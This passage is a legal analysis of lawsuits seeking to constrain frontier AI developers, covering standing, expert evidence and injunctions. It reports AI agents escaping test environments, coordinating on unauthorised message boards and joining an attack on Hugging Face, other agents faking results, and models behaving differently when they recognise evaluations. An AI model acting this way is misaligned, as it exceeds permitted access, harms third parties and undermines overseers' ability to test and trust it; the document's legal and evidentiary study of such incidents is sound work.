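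No California statute prohibits companies from developing artificial general intelligence or letting AI systems do AI research. The nonprofits seem to be relying on public nuisance law to challenge those practices. They accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computers, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Both are among the main elements of California's definition of a nuisance.

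The companies can reply with a good argument that the nonprofits are using the UCL to get around a limit in California's nuisance statute. The statute lets a private person sue over a public nuisance if it is specially injurious to that person, "but not otherwise." The nonprofits can answer that creating a public nuisance is also a crime in California, and that *Stop Youth Addiction* allows them to base a UCL claim on a violation of criminal law.

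The most relevant precedent is *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013). Customers accused the bank of violating a federal law on disclosing account fees, but Congress had repealed the section that let customers sue under it. California's Supreme Court still let them sue under the UCL. The court distinguished a statute that gives private people no right to sue from one that bars them from suing under any law. A judge who reads "but not otherwise" as a complete bar would probably reject the nuisance theory, and therefore much of the case against self-improvement and superintelligence.

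### Borrowing SB 53 and the hacking laws

Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties, but under *Rose* that alone shouldn't stop a nonprofit from borrowing the statute to seek an injunction. California's legislature can expressly block this route, as it did in its 2018 consumer privacy act, which says that violations of the act can't be the basis for a private suit under any other law. SB 53's enforcement clause has no such wording.

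Borrowing SB 53 would achieve little for someone who wants a freeze. If OpenAI broke a promise in its published safety framework, a judge could order it to keep that promise, but she could not use SB 53 to forbid a training run that the framework allows.

The hacking laws fit the facts better. A California criminal statute and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act both prohibit breaking into other people's computers, and LASST's September suit against OpenAI uses the state law. The main difficulty is proving intent, because the state law requires the defendant to have entered the system knowingly, and OpenAI says it didn't learn of the July attack until Hugging Face told it. AB 316 bars the company from arguing in its defense that the AI acted autonomously, but it doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew.

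The plaintiffs can respond that OpenAI knew after July that its agents might break into other systems, and that it kept running them. Each later incident strengthens this argument. It is uncertain whether a court would treat knowledge of a risk as knowledge of a particular break-in, because the legislators who wrote the statute had human hackers in mind.

If the nonprofits won completely on hacking, a judge could order OpenAI to isolate its agents properly. But to justify freezing the models' capabilities, which the nonprofits also want, she would also have to find that no available containment works. The plaintiffs claim that "there is no reliable method to control" the systems, but they would have to prove it with evidence about each company's safeguards.

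### Whether the practices are unfair

A practice can be unfair under the UCL without breaking any other law. California's courts disagree about how to test for unfairness when the plaintiff isn't a competitor of the defendant. Some weigh the harm a practice causes against its usefulness. Others require the plaintiff to tie the practice to a specific public policy in a statute, a regulation or the constitution. The second test is harder for the nonprofits to meet, because California has no legislated policy against making AI more capable.

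Under the balancing test, the judge would compare the added benefits of *more capable* models with their added dangers. She would decide without a jury, because UCL claims carry no right to one. Her decision could depend on which experts she finds credible. If she accepted a one-in-four chance of disaster as an estimate of what these five companies would cause, that risk would outweigh almost any benefit.

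Hetzscholdt finds the plaintiffs' evidence of safety problems increasingly persuasive but doubts they will get the injunction. He thinks they confuse an incomplete understanding of AI models with an inability to control them, and points out that nobody can perfectly predict how aircraft or drugs will behave either. This is a fair criticism of the claim that developers' ignorance by itself makes their work unlawful. But regulators test aircraft and drugs before companies can sell them. Nobody has to approve a frontier model, so the comparison also supports the nonprofits' point that other dangerous industries don't regulate themselves.

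The companies could argue that a judge shouldn't impose a freeze because the legislature considered catastrophic risk and chose, in SB 53, to require transparency, but this defence would probably fail. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), California's Supreme Court held that the UCL can't be used against conduct the legislature has permitted, but said that failing to prohibit an activity is different from making it lawful. SB 53 requires developers to publish information about dangerous models but doesn't give them permission to build any model they like.

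A related defence is more likely to work. California judges can decline to apply the UCL where doing so would require them to regulate an industry. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a hospital district objected to how an insurer paid for care through a middleman that later went bankrupt. The appeals court refused to intervene because it would have had to decide how health plans should share financial risk. Deciding which models count as more capable, and how long to keep them off the market, would be at least as hard.

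The UCL's ban on fraudulent practices is a poor fit for this case. A private plaintiff who sues over a false statement generally has to show that she relied on it, and the nonprofits' main evidence is executives' frank statements about the danger. Customers have an easier time suing over ordinary advertising. A federal magistrate judge in California let part of a proposed class action over Anthropic's advertising of usage limits on its more expensive Claude plans go ahead, calling the advertising "plausibly misleading," according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*. Someone who paid for such a plan has plainly lost money, but her suit can change only the advertising and the price.

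### How a campaign group can lose money or property

Until 2004, anyone could sue under the UCL without having been harmed. Some lawyers abused this by threatening garages and nail salons over trivial violations and demanding settlements. California's voters responded with Proposition 64. A private plaintiff now has to show three things:

1. She has suffered an injury in fact.
2. She has lost money or property.
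3. The unfair competition caused the loss.

Article III of the US Constitution doesn't bind state courts, so the nonprofits can sue there by showing that the companies' practices have already caused them a loss, even a tiny one. They don't have to show that an AI catastrophe is imminent. Judges deciding the merits can then consider the danger to everyone else.

*California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) shows how a nonprofit can meet these requirements. Aetna, a health insurer, allegedly threatened to drop doctors who sent patients to providers outside its network. The association, which represents doctors, said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy and helping doctors respond. At an assumed $50 an hour, that time was worth $10,000 to $12,500. The California Supreme Court held that an organization can count such costs if it was responding to a practice that threatened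 a genuine mission it already had, but can't count the cost of preparing or pursuing the lawsuit. The court didn't decide whether Aetna's policy was illegal.

The four nonprofits similarly say they have diverted resources from planned work. EconoTimes reports that the complaint makes this claim for Irreplaceable in particular. Hayes quotes the groups in *Nonprofits Allege OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic Can't Control Their AI* as having to deal with "near-daily crises."

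Each plaintiff has a stronger case on one part of the *Aetna* test than on the other. The Alliance for Secure AI can easily show that dangerous AI threatens its mission, but because it exists to campaign on AI, the companies can say it would have spent the money on AI anyway. Heat Initiative can more easily show that work on loss of control took staff away from other projects, but it has to explain how loss of control threatens a mission about children. Its chief executive, Brooke Istook, says the suit is meant to protect children's "entire future." Human extinction would end that future, but it would also end the mission of every museum and animal shelter in California. A judge will want a narrower connection, because otherwise almost any charity could sue.

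Under an earlier decision, a group's prior opposition to a practice doesn't disqualify it as a plaintiff. The Animal Legal Defense Fund had long opposed foie gras when it accused a restaurant in Napa of serving it illegally. In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. LT Napa Partners* (2015), a California appeals court accepted evidence that the group had diverted staff and money to deal with that restaurant. However, the group could connect its spending to one business and one alleged violation.

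The AI groups should therefore present timesheets rather than general statements about crises. A record showing that two employees dropped a planned report in July and spent three weeks advising schools about OpenAI's escaped agents would be good evidence. The same employees' work on a general campaign for AI regulation would be much weaker evidence, since they might have done it even if no company had broken the law. The July work would show a loss caused by OpenAI but not by Meta, so the plaintiffs need to show a loss caused by each defendant. A court can normally grant an injunction if just one of the plaintiffs has standing.

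The companies' best challenge to *Aetna* comes from Proposition 64, whose statement of purpose says that plaintiffs should meet the US Constitution's standard for injury. When California's Supreme Court decided *Aetna*, federal courts often let organizations sue over diverted resources. A year later, the US Supreme Court rejected that kind of argument in the mifepristone case. The companies can ask California's courts to follow that decision, but a trial judge in San Francisco has to apply *Aetna* until the state's Supreme Court changes it. Moving the case to federal court wouldn't necessarily help them either, because a federal judge who finds that the plaintiffs lack standing normally has to send the case back to the state court where it started.

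Lawyers doubted this kind of claim even before the nonprofits filed. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* gave their answer in its headline as "Not So Fast." That seems too pessimistic about standing in California. If the nonprofits kept good records, they have a reasonable chance of establishing standing, but a much smaller chance of getting the freeze.

### Public-interest standing in Washington and the Netherlands

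The District of Columbia's consumer protection statute lets a public-interest organization sue even if it has lost no money. The organization can sue on behalf of consumers who could have sued themselves, as long as it has a close enough connection to their interests. In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Hormel Foods* (2021), the District's highest court let the nonprofit challenge advertisements that called meat "natural," even though it had suffered no injury that would give it standing in federal court.

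The statute is mainly useful for challenging what companies tell their customers. In 2024 the same court revived an environmental group's case against Coca-Cola over its sustainability claims, ruling that broad promises about the future can be misleading. A nonprofit could similarly sue a developer that advertised its model as thoroughly tested when it wasn't. But the practice has to affect consumers, so the statute probably doesn't cover an agent that escapes from an internal test before anyone can buy the model, or most work on self-improvement. A developer could also end many cases by changing its advertising.

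Dutch law goes further and lets a foundation or association ask a court to protect other people's interests without having suffered a loss of its own, provided its statutes commit it to those interests and it represents them adequately. In 2026 a Dutch nonprofit successfully sued xAI over sexual images that its Grok model produced. That case concerned a recognisable harm that was already happening to identifiable people, and a company can stop a model from producing such images without halting the model's development. The result is encouraging for groups that want to sue over a particular abuse, but it is weak evidence that a court would order a freeze.

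The Dutch climate cases are closer to what the American nonprofits want, because they were about future harm to everyone. In a case brought by the Urgenda foundation, the Dutch Supreme Court in 2019 upheld an order that made the government cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level. Another group, Milieudefensie, then persuaded a trial court to order Shell to cut its emissions by 45%. An appeals court overturned that order in 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to help limit dangerous climate change, but found too little scientific agreement on the percentage that a single company had to cut. AI safety groups would face the same problem in a Dutch court, because even experts who agree that frontier models are dangerous disagree about how capable a model has to be before a company should stop.

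## Proving AI risk with scientific evidence

Shell won its Dutch appeal because scientists did not agree on the percentage by which it should cut its emissions. In the United States, a developer can raise that kind of objection before trial by asking the judge to exclude the plaintiff's expert testimony. OpenAI did this in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which went to trial in 2026. The judge let a leading computer scientist describe the dangers of AI but barred him from discussing extinction.

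### How a judge screens experts

Federal judges follow Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which draws on *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The committee notes printed with U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) list the questions that the Supreme Court suggested in *Daubert* for judging a scientific method:

- Can other people test it, and have they?
- Has it gone through peer review and publication?
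- What is its known or potential error rate?
- Do any standards control how experts use it?
- Do scientists in the field generally accept it?

A method doesn't have to satisfy all five factors. Judges also consider whether the expert did the research before the lawsuit, whether she accounted for obvious alternative explanations, and whether her opinion goes too far beyond her data. She has to show that her method is reliable, not that her conclusion is correct, so two experts who contradict each other can both testify.

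According to the notes, judges rarely rejected experts after *Daubert*. But in *Engilis v. Monsanto Company*, Judge Morgan Christen (2025) made clear for the Ninth Circuit that there is no presumption in favour of admitting an expert.

Under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), California judges exclude an expert's opinion if it relies on material that experts don't reasonably use, if the material doesn't support it, or if it is speculative. In a September 2025 ruling on experts in the social media cases, the Los Angeles County Superior Court discussed two appeals that show the difference between admissible and inadmissible opinions.

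In *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), a son blamed diesel exhaust for his father's lymphoma, although no study had linked the two. The appeals court let his experts testify. It reasoned that scientists can draw a conclusion from several kinds of related evidence, and that the first victims of a new danger shouldn't lose because the research is unfinished. In *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), an expert blamed diabetes drugs for heart failure based on a single trial, whose researchers had warned that the result might be a false positive. He admitted that the result could have been due to chance, and he ignored human studies that found no link. The court upheld the decision to exclude his testimony.

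*Garner* helps people suing AI developers, because the research lags behind the products. *Onglyza* shows the risk of building a case on one striking result. California also has an older rule, from *People v. Kelly* (1976), that a jury can't hear evidence based on a new scientific technique until scientists generally accept the technique. Judges don't usually apply that rule to an expert's ordinary opinions, but a developer could invoke it against evidence from a new automated test for whether a model is deceptive, for example.

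### Two questions about causation

In a case about a toxic substance, the plaintiff must prove general causation, that the substance can cause this kind of injury, and specific causation, that it caused the plaintiff's injury. Peter Engilis sprayed the weedkiller Roundup at his Florida homes for 25 years and developed a blood cancer. His expert, an oncologist, listed the possible causes and eliminated them one by one, which is an accepted method. But he eliminated obesity without knowing whether Engilis was obese. When lawyers pressed him, he said that obesity wasn't a risk factor, but he gave no good reason for dismissing the research linking it to the cancer.

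Judge Vince Chhabria, who also dismissed *Cousart*, excluded the oncologist's opinion. Engilis had no other evidence of specific causation, so he lost without a trial, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed.

A psychiatrist in a chatbot suicide case would have to consider depression, earlier attempts, bullying, family conflict and other websites in the same way. She wouldn't have to show that the chatbot was the only cause, because California's test is whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm.

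Statistics can help to prove specific causation if an exposure multiplies the risk enough. If exposed people face R times the normal risk, the share of their cases that the exposure caused is:

(R − 1) ÷ R

The share passes one half only when the risk more than doubles, as in the example of the pathogen planned with a model. Courts treat this threshold as useful but not decisive. In *Garner*, one expert estimated that the exhaust had added less than 0.4% to the father's risk of cancer. About 40% of Americans get cancer at some point, so the exhaust came nowhere near doubling his risk. The court still let the expert testify that the exhaust was probably a cause.

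### What studies of chatbots would prove

The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for judges, explains that epidemiologists study whether people exposed to something develop a disease more often. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis et al., 2026) took a similar approach in a survey of 20,847 people. Those who used AI every day had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. Even if AI use caused the whole difference, it would explain less than a quarter of the depression among daily users. The survey also can't distinguish people whom AI made depressed from depressed people who turned to AI. Because of these limits, OpenAI might want to present the study to a jury in its own defense.

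In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or voice and for different kinds of conversation. Heavier users reported more loneliness and emotional dependence. But the trial didn't randomise the amount of use, so this result is only a correlation, and every group used a chatbot, so there was no comparison with people who didn't. The trial might be more useful to the Raines as evidence of what OpenAI knew, because OpenAI staff helped run the study and published it a month before Adam died.

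Other studies look at people who have already come to harm. Olsen and colleagues (2026) searched the records of about 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 whose chatbot use may have hurt them, often by reinforcing delusions. The researchers could count only the cases clinicians recorded, and they had no comparison group. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them. In about a fifth of their messages, the chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient. This finding supports an account of how a delusion grows, but the sample doesn't show how often that happens, because the researchers chose people who reported harm.

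McBain and colleagues (2025) of the research organisation RAND put each of 30 questions about suicide to versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times, and asked 13 clinicians to rate how risky it would be to answer each question. None of the chatbots answered every question, but ChatGPT gave direct answers to 78% of the high-risk questions, Claude to 69% and Gemini to 20%.

A family could use the difference between the products to help argue that a more cautious design was feasible. OpenAI would reply that Gemini also refused harmless questions, that the researchers tested single questions rather than long conversations, and that OpenAI has since replaced the model they tested.

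None of these studies measured whether chatbots raise the suicide rate. Under *Garner*, a California expert could combine them into an opinion that a chatbot can worsen a vulnerable person's delusions or suicidal thinking, and she would probably get to testify. A federal judge might find the gap between the data and that opinion too wide and exclude it.

Families have an advantage over Engilis, though, because a jury can read the whole conversation with the chatbot, whereas nobody can watch a weedkiller act on a cell. People also don't need epidemiology to believe that words can push someone towards suicide. In 2019 Massachusetts's highest court upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who as a teenager had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself. So the chat logs, interpreted by a psychiatrist, will probably matter more than any published study.

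### Ranking the evidence on catastrophic risk

In a case about catastrophic risk, the general question is whether a model can do the dangerous thing, and the specific question is whether it did or, in a suit to prevent harm, how likely it is that it will. The table ranks four kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | Can others test it? | Is the error rate known? | Do experts accept it? |
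|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation of a real incident | Yes, if they get the logs | Partly | Yes, the methods resemble those for ordinary hacking |
| Capability evaluation | Yes, if they get the model | For the test, but not for the real world | Widely used, without an agreed standard |
| Survey of experts | They can repeat the survey but not check the forecast | No | As a measure of opinion only |
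| One expert's probability of extinction | No | No | No |

The leading incident investigation is the August 2026 report on the Hugging Face attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In it, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They took no payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 had joined the attack. The investigators gathered this evidence of the attack before California sued.

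OpenAI's strongest objection would be that the investigators saw too little. They agreed the scope with the company, and nearly all their data covered 7 to 13 July, according to Redwood Research, the AI safety organization where Greenblatt works. The agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, but both facts fell outside the investigation. However, OpenAI would find it awkward to complain about limits it had agreed to. Its lawyers could also question which records can be trusted, since noze reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. They could accuse one investigator of bias for calling the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence, a blog.

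The plaintiff also couldn't just give the jury METR's report, because it is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts. Federal courts can admit the findings of official investigations, but METR is a private body. In California, under *People v. Sanchez* (2016), an expert can't repeat case-specific facts from someone else's report unless other evidence proves them. The plaintiff would need the investigators to testify or would need to get the logs.

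METR has also documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The list makes it harder to call the July incident a freak event. It doesn't show how often such incidents occur, because nobody outside the companies knows how many times the agents ran without trouble.

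Capability evaluations are better suited to the general question. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues asked difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists scored about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. Another team can repeat such a test and calculate its margin of error.

The defence would argue that answering questions is not the same as growing a virus. This is a strong objection, and a plaintiff would need evidence from real laboratory work to answer it. Test scores may also understate or overstate what a model does in ordinary use, because models can behave differently when they are being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025) found that leading models could often tell an evaluation from ordinary use.

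Developers face the same difficulty when they rely on reassuring results. If an agent never escapes in 300 test runs, its true escape rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, running the agent 10,000 times would lead to about 100 escapes.

Surveys can help an expert witness whom the defence calls an alarmist, because they show that other researchers also take the risks of AI seriously. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, and the median respondent put the chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5%. When the question specified that humans had failed to control AI, the median rose to 10%. A defence lawyer would point out that a narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Different respondents answered each version, but the result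 suggests that the wording influenced their estimates. Only about 15% of the people contacted responded, and people who are expert at building AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists put the risk of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the estimate from forecasters with strong track records.

One expert's estimate of the probability of human extinction is even weaker evidence, because there are no past human extinctions to check it against. The expert can explain her reasoning, but she can't show how often it has been right. EDF's scientists, by contrast, could feed DDT to kestrels and measure the eggshells.

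### Stuart Russell's testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable mission for profit. Musk's expert on AI was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who has studied the subject for nearly fifty years. Russell's four opinions were that AI is a powerful technology, that it poses substantial risks without more work on controlling it, that companies have strong incentives to pursue it despite those risks, and that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody addressed them.

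OpenAI tried to exclude all four. According to Local News Matters, its lawyer said at a hearing in March 2026 that Russell had no scientific basis for putting the risk of extinction at 1 to 3% a year for ten years. That adds up to 10 to 26% over the decade. The lawyer also argued that the testimony might make jurors afraid for their own families.

In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California admitted Russell's first three opinions even though he hadn't assessed OpenAI's own safety practices. This fits the notes to Rule 702, which allow an expert to teach the jury general principles without applying them to the case.

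The judge excluded Russell's opinion on catastrophe. Musk's side had confirmed that Russell did not adopt the extinction probabilities as his own, and she held that an expert can't merely pass on other people's claims. She also thought the unsupported numbers would prejudice the jury far more than they would inform it.

Musk's lawyer tried again on 30 April, arguing that experts worldwide believe AI could kill everyone. Gonzalez Rogers said that Russell could testify to "the risks I've found credible" but not to extinction or catastrophe, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). She added that a federal court might one day hold a trial on whether AI had damaged humanity, but that this was not that trial.

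Russell, whose fee was $5,000 an hour, told the jury about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users who spiral into psychosis, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). He also said that the race to build artificial general intelligence was itself a threat. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* pointed out that none of this testimony showed that OpenAI had broken a particular promise.

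The order is a smaller defeat for safety advocates than it looks. Gonzalez Rogers did not rule that catastrophic risk is unscientific, and the case was about a charity. In a suit over containment, the danger of an escape would be central, so a judge would have more reason to admit testimony about it. An expert would also do better to use OpenAI's own records to estimate the chance of another escape than to borrow a probability of extinction. In the nonprofits' suit under the Unfair Competition Law, a judge would decide without a jury, so most of the concern about frightening jurors would not apply.

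### Developers' warnings as evidence

A plaintiff may be able to present a chief executive's statements to the jury even if her expert couldn't testify to the same claims. Courts generally admit a party's own statements against it, and those statements don't have to meet the standard for expert testimony. A judge could still exclude an executive's guess about extinction as unfairly prejudicial.

Each statement normally counts only against the company whose representative made it. Dario Amodei's 25% estimate is not an admission by Google. Sam Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world may not count even against OpenAI, because he made it months before the company existed.

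Warnings from people who have left a company are harder to use. Gonzalez Rogers excluded a former OpenAI executive's posts about why he had resigned, because they were hearsay and Musk had no other relevant use for them. She also excluded a *Wall Street Journal* article. But she allowed two former board members to answer questions about an article they had written, because the questions concerned their own statements. The nonprofits suing five developers rely heavily on news stories in their complaint, so they will need witnesses or documents to prove the same facts at trial.

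A safety framework can also help show what reasonable care requires. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary standards, including the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, already have legal force in this way. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), California's Supreme Court let a jury consider a police department's own safety rules when deciding whether an officer had driven carelessly. A developer that ignored its own framework would face the same kind of evidence. It could reply that breaking an ambitious promise isn't necessarily careless, since the law may require less than the developer promised.

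Following industry practice is not a complete defence either. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not equipping it with a working radio receiver, although few tugs had one. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. If live monitoring of hacking tests is similarly cheap, a developer couldn't excuse failing to do it by showing that its rivals didn't do it either.

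All this gives companies a reason to publish vaguer frameworks and write fewer warnings, and the Wan family's use of the Model Spec might have the same effect. Kierans and colleagues think that good documentation lowers a responsible company's liability, and cite research on nuclear security that involved judges, lawyers and insurers. That is plausible for a company that can prove it did the tests, but one that skipped them has more to gain from saying nothing.

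The law partly corrects for this, because not knowing about a danger is a poor defence. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court ruled that asbestos makers had a duty to test their products and should be judged as if they knew what experts in their field knew. A developer that avoided studying a danger could therefore be liable for what the study would have found. But the plaintiff would have to prove what it would have found, which is much harder than citing the company's own report.

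### Records from inside the company

Internal records can avoid many of these problems because they often count as the company's own statements, and engineers write them before anyone hires an expert. Musk's case rested largely on these records. The unsealed ones included emails, texts and a 2017 diary entry in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, discussed possibly moving to a for-profit model, according to Particle News' *Judge Clears Musk’s OpenAI Lawsuit for March Jury Trial*. Gonzalez Rogers found enough evidence to send the main claims to a jury.

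Someone suing over the Hugging Face attack should start with what METR's investigators couldn't cover, such as the message boards that agents had used since May. If engineers noticed the boards and managers let the tests continue, a jury would need little scientific evidence to find that OpenAI had been careless.

OpenAI may have hired lawyers to investigate, and could then claim that their findings are confidential. In Musk's case, Gonzalez Rogers stopped the company from benefiting from that kind of secrecy. Its witnesses could say they had consulted lawyers about Altman's brief dismissal in 2023, but not that a prominent firm had independently investigated it. By the same reasoning, OpenAI might not be able to cite an outside review of its containment without letting the plaintiff examine how the reviewers did their work.

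The plaintiff's experts would also need ordinary operating data to calculate how often losses of control occur. California alleges more than 80. If those occurred in 10,000 test runs, the rate was about 0.8%, and another would be almost certain within a few thousand runs under the same conditions, but if they occurred in 10 million, the rate was a thousand times lower. Probably only OpenAI knows which figure is closer.

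## What courts can order and what could block them

A plaintiff who can prove that a developer's agents keep escaping still needs a court order to stop the escapes, and she may need it long before trial. The states that sued Meta in 2023 over teenagers' use of social media didn't get to trial until August 2026. A frontier developer would release several new models in that time.

### Winning an order before trial

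In federal court, the test for a preliminary injunction comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), which began as a NEPA case. Environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because it can injure whales. The lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not put right later. The Supreme Court held that this was too lenient and that a plaintiff must show four things:

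1. She is likely to win the case.
2. She is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction.
3. The balance of hardships favours her.
4. The injunction is in the public interest.

The Court lifted the disputed restrictions because it found that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed any harm to the whales. A developer could similarly argue that America needs to stay ahead of China in AI, though judges defer more readily to military officers than to companies on national security.

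Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in dissent that courts had sometimes accepted a lower likelihood of harm when the plaintiff's case was very strong, and she didn't think the majority had ended that practice. The Ninth Circuit has since let plaintiffs get an injunction with a less certain case if the hardships tip sharply in their favour, but they must still show that harm is likely.

California state judges instead use the sliding scale that Jane Doe's lawyers invoked, weighing the plaintiff's chance of winning together with the harm to each side.

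Governments can get injunctions more easily under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a dispute over which wastes a company could put in a disposal site. If a law specifically authorises an injunction and the government shows that it will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. If the defendant then shows that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm, the judge compares the actual harms to both sides. California's Unfair Competition Law authorises injunctions, so the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could use this rule against OpenAI.

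The state has a second advantage over a nonprofit because it doesn't have to post security when it wins a preliminary injunction. California requires private plaintiffs to post security to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. The four nonprofits that want to freeze five developers' models could hardly post security for billions of dollars in losses.

In 2020, California and three cities persuaded a San Francisco judge to order Uber and Lyft, before any trial, to stop treating their drivers as independent contractors. An appeals court suspended the order, then upheld it in October. Less than two weeks later, voters approved a measure that exempted the companies, so they never had to comply. The case shows that a California judge will order a large company to change its whole business before trial, but an appeal can delay that change until the law changes.

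Part of that delay depends on how the judge words the order. In California, an appeal automatically suspends an injunction that requires a company to do something new, but not one that forbids it from doing something. A plaintiff should therefore ask the judge to forbid hacking tests on any system that can reach the internet, rather than to make OpenAI build a better test environment. Judges look at an order's practical effect as well as its wording, so careful wording won't always prevent the suspension.

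### A small chance of an extreme harm

Suppose a trial is 18 months away, and until then a developer's tests and training carry a 1-in-1,000 chance of a model escaping and causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. Better containment would cost $200 million and remove 90% of the risk. Halting both would remove all of the risk but cost the developer $40 billion.

A federal judge applying *Winter* would probably refuse both orders if this were the only harm. A 0.1% chance isn't likely, and the size of the disaster doesn't help because likelihood is a separate requirement. The plaintiff would do better to rely on a smaller and more probable harm. In the earlier illustration, OpenAI's repairs prevented 90% of its agents' intrusions and left 0.8 a year. The chance of at least one more within 18 months would then be:

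1 − e^(−0.8 × 1.5) ≈ 70%

Money cannot easily repair the harm from a break-in that exposes private records. But the plaintiff would have to show that it was itself a likely victim, and probably only a frequent target such as Hugging Face could do that. The plaintiff could then raise the risk of catastrophe when the judge considered the public interest.

A nonprofit in a California court could ask the judge to weigh the extreme harm directly. The containment order would prevent $9 billion of expected harm for $200 million, so it would be worth making even if the nonprofit had exaggerated the risk tenfold. The halt would cost four times the expected harm it prevented, and would be worth ordering only if the chance of disaster were above 1 in 250. Judges rarely do this calculation, but they do compare the cost of an order with the harm it would prevent.

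Under *IT Corp.*, the state might not have to prove the 1-in-1,000 figure. A $200 million expense probably isn't grave harm to a company that can spend $40 billion, so once the state showed that it would probably win, the presumption in its favour would stand. If the state asked for the halt instead, the developer could easily show grave harm, and the judge would have to decide how likely the disaster was, the question on which the scientific evidence is weakest.

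### Four possible orders

If a company disobeys an injunction, a judge can hold it in contempt, often fining it for each day it doesn't comply. She can do this only if the order is clear about what the company must do. The table compares four orders a plaintiff might want.

| Order | What the judge must define | How she could check it | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop false safety claims | Which claims are false | Compare them with internal records | Publicity |
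| Report incidents and admit an outside auditor | What counts as an incident and what the auditor may see | The auditor's reports | Testing and release, indirectly |
| Meet a containment standard before testing | What the test environment must withstand | Network logs and outside attempts to break out | Testing, and training that uses the same environment |
| Halt a class of training | Which models or methods the order covers | Computing records or tests of the model | Training |

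An order against false claims is the easiest to write. A judge could forbid a company from calling its tests isolated when agents can reach the internet. The First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising, so the company would have little basis for a free-speech defence. But except for what SB 53 requires it to publish, the company could comply by saying less, without changing its practices.

In the second order, a judge could require a report whenever an agent makes an unauthorised connection out of a test environment, even if nobody is hurt, and could give the auditor more access than METR's investigators had after the Hugging Face attack. The auditor couldn't stop a dangerous test without further powers, but the plaintiff could use the auditor's reports as evidence for a stronger order.

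A containment standard could list precautions, which would be easy to check but would soon go out of date. It could instead require a result, such as an escape rate below 1 in 1,000 runs, which would last longer but be hard to prove. The developer would need about 3,000 runs without an escape to show that rate with 95% confidence, and an agent that recognised the test might behave better than usual. The judge could have outside security experts attack the test environment themselves, so that the result wouldn't depend on the agent's behaviour.

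A judge could halt a class of training by limiting the computing power used, which is the measure SB 53 uses to define frontier models. She could check compliance from the developer's computing records, but the limit would gradually weaken. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability each year, after three years a developer could stay within the limit while training a model that would once have needed eight times as much computing. The nonprofits instead want a limit on capability. A developer doesn't know exactly how capable a model is until it has done at least some of the training, so it might not discover that it had broken the order until the dangerous model existed.

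The containment standard is therefore the best of the four for a plaintiff worried about loss of control. It directly changes a dangerous practice, and a judge could supervise it with expert help.

### What the Meta cases produced

The lawsuits over children's use of Facebook and Instagram are the closest completed example of courts and states changing how a large technology company designs its products. New Mexico won the larger of the two March 2026 verdicts against Meta.

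New Mexico's case had two trials, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). A jury heard the consumer protection claims from 2 February to 24 March, and Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the public nuisance claim without a jury in May. The jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million, according to a briefing by the New Mexico Department of Justice. The state had avoided Section 230 by suing over the company's own design decisions.

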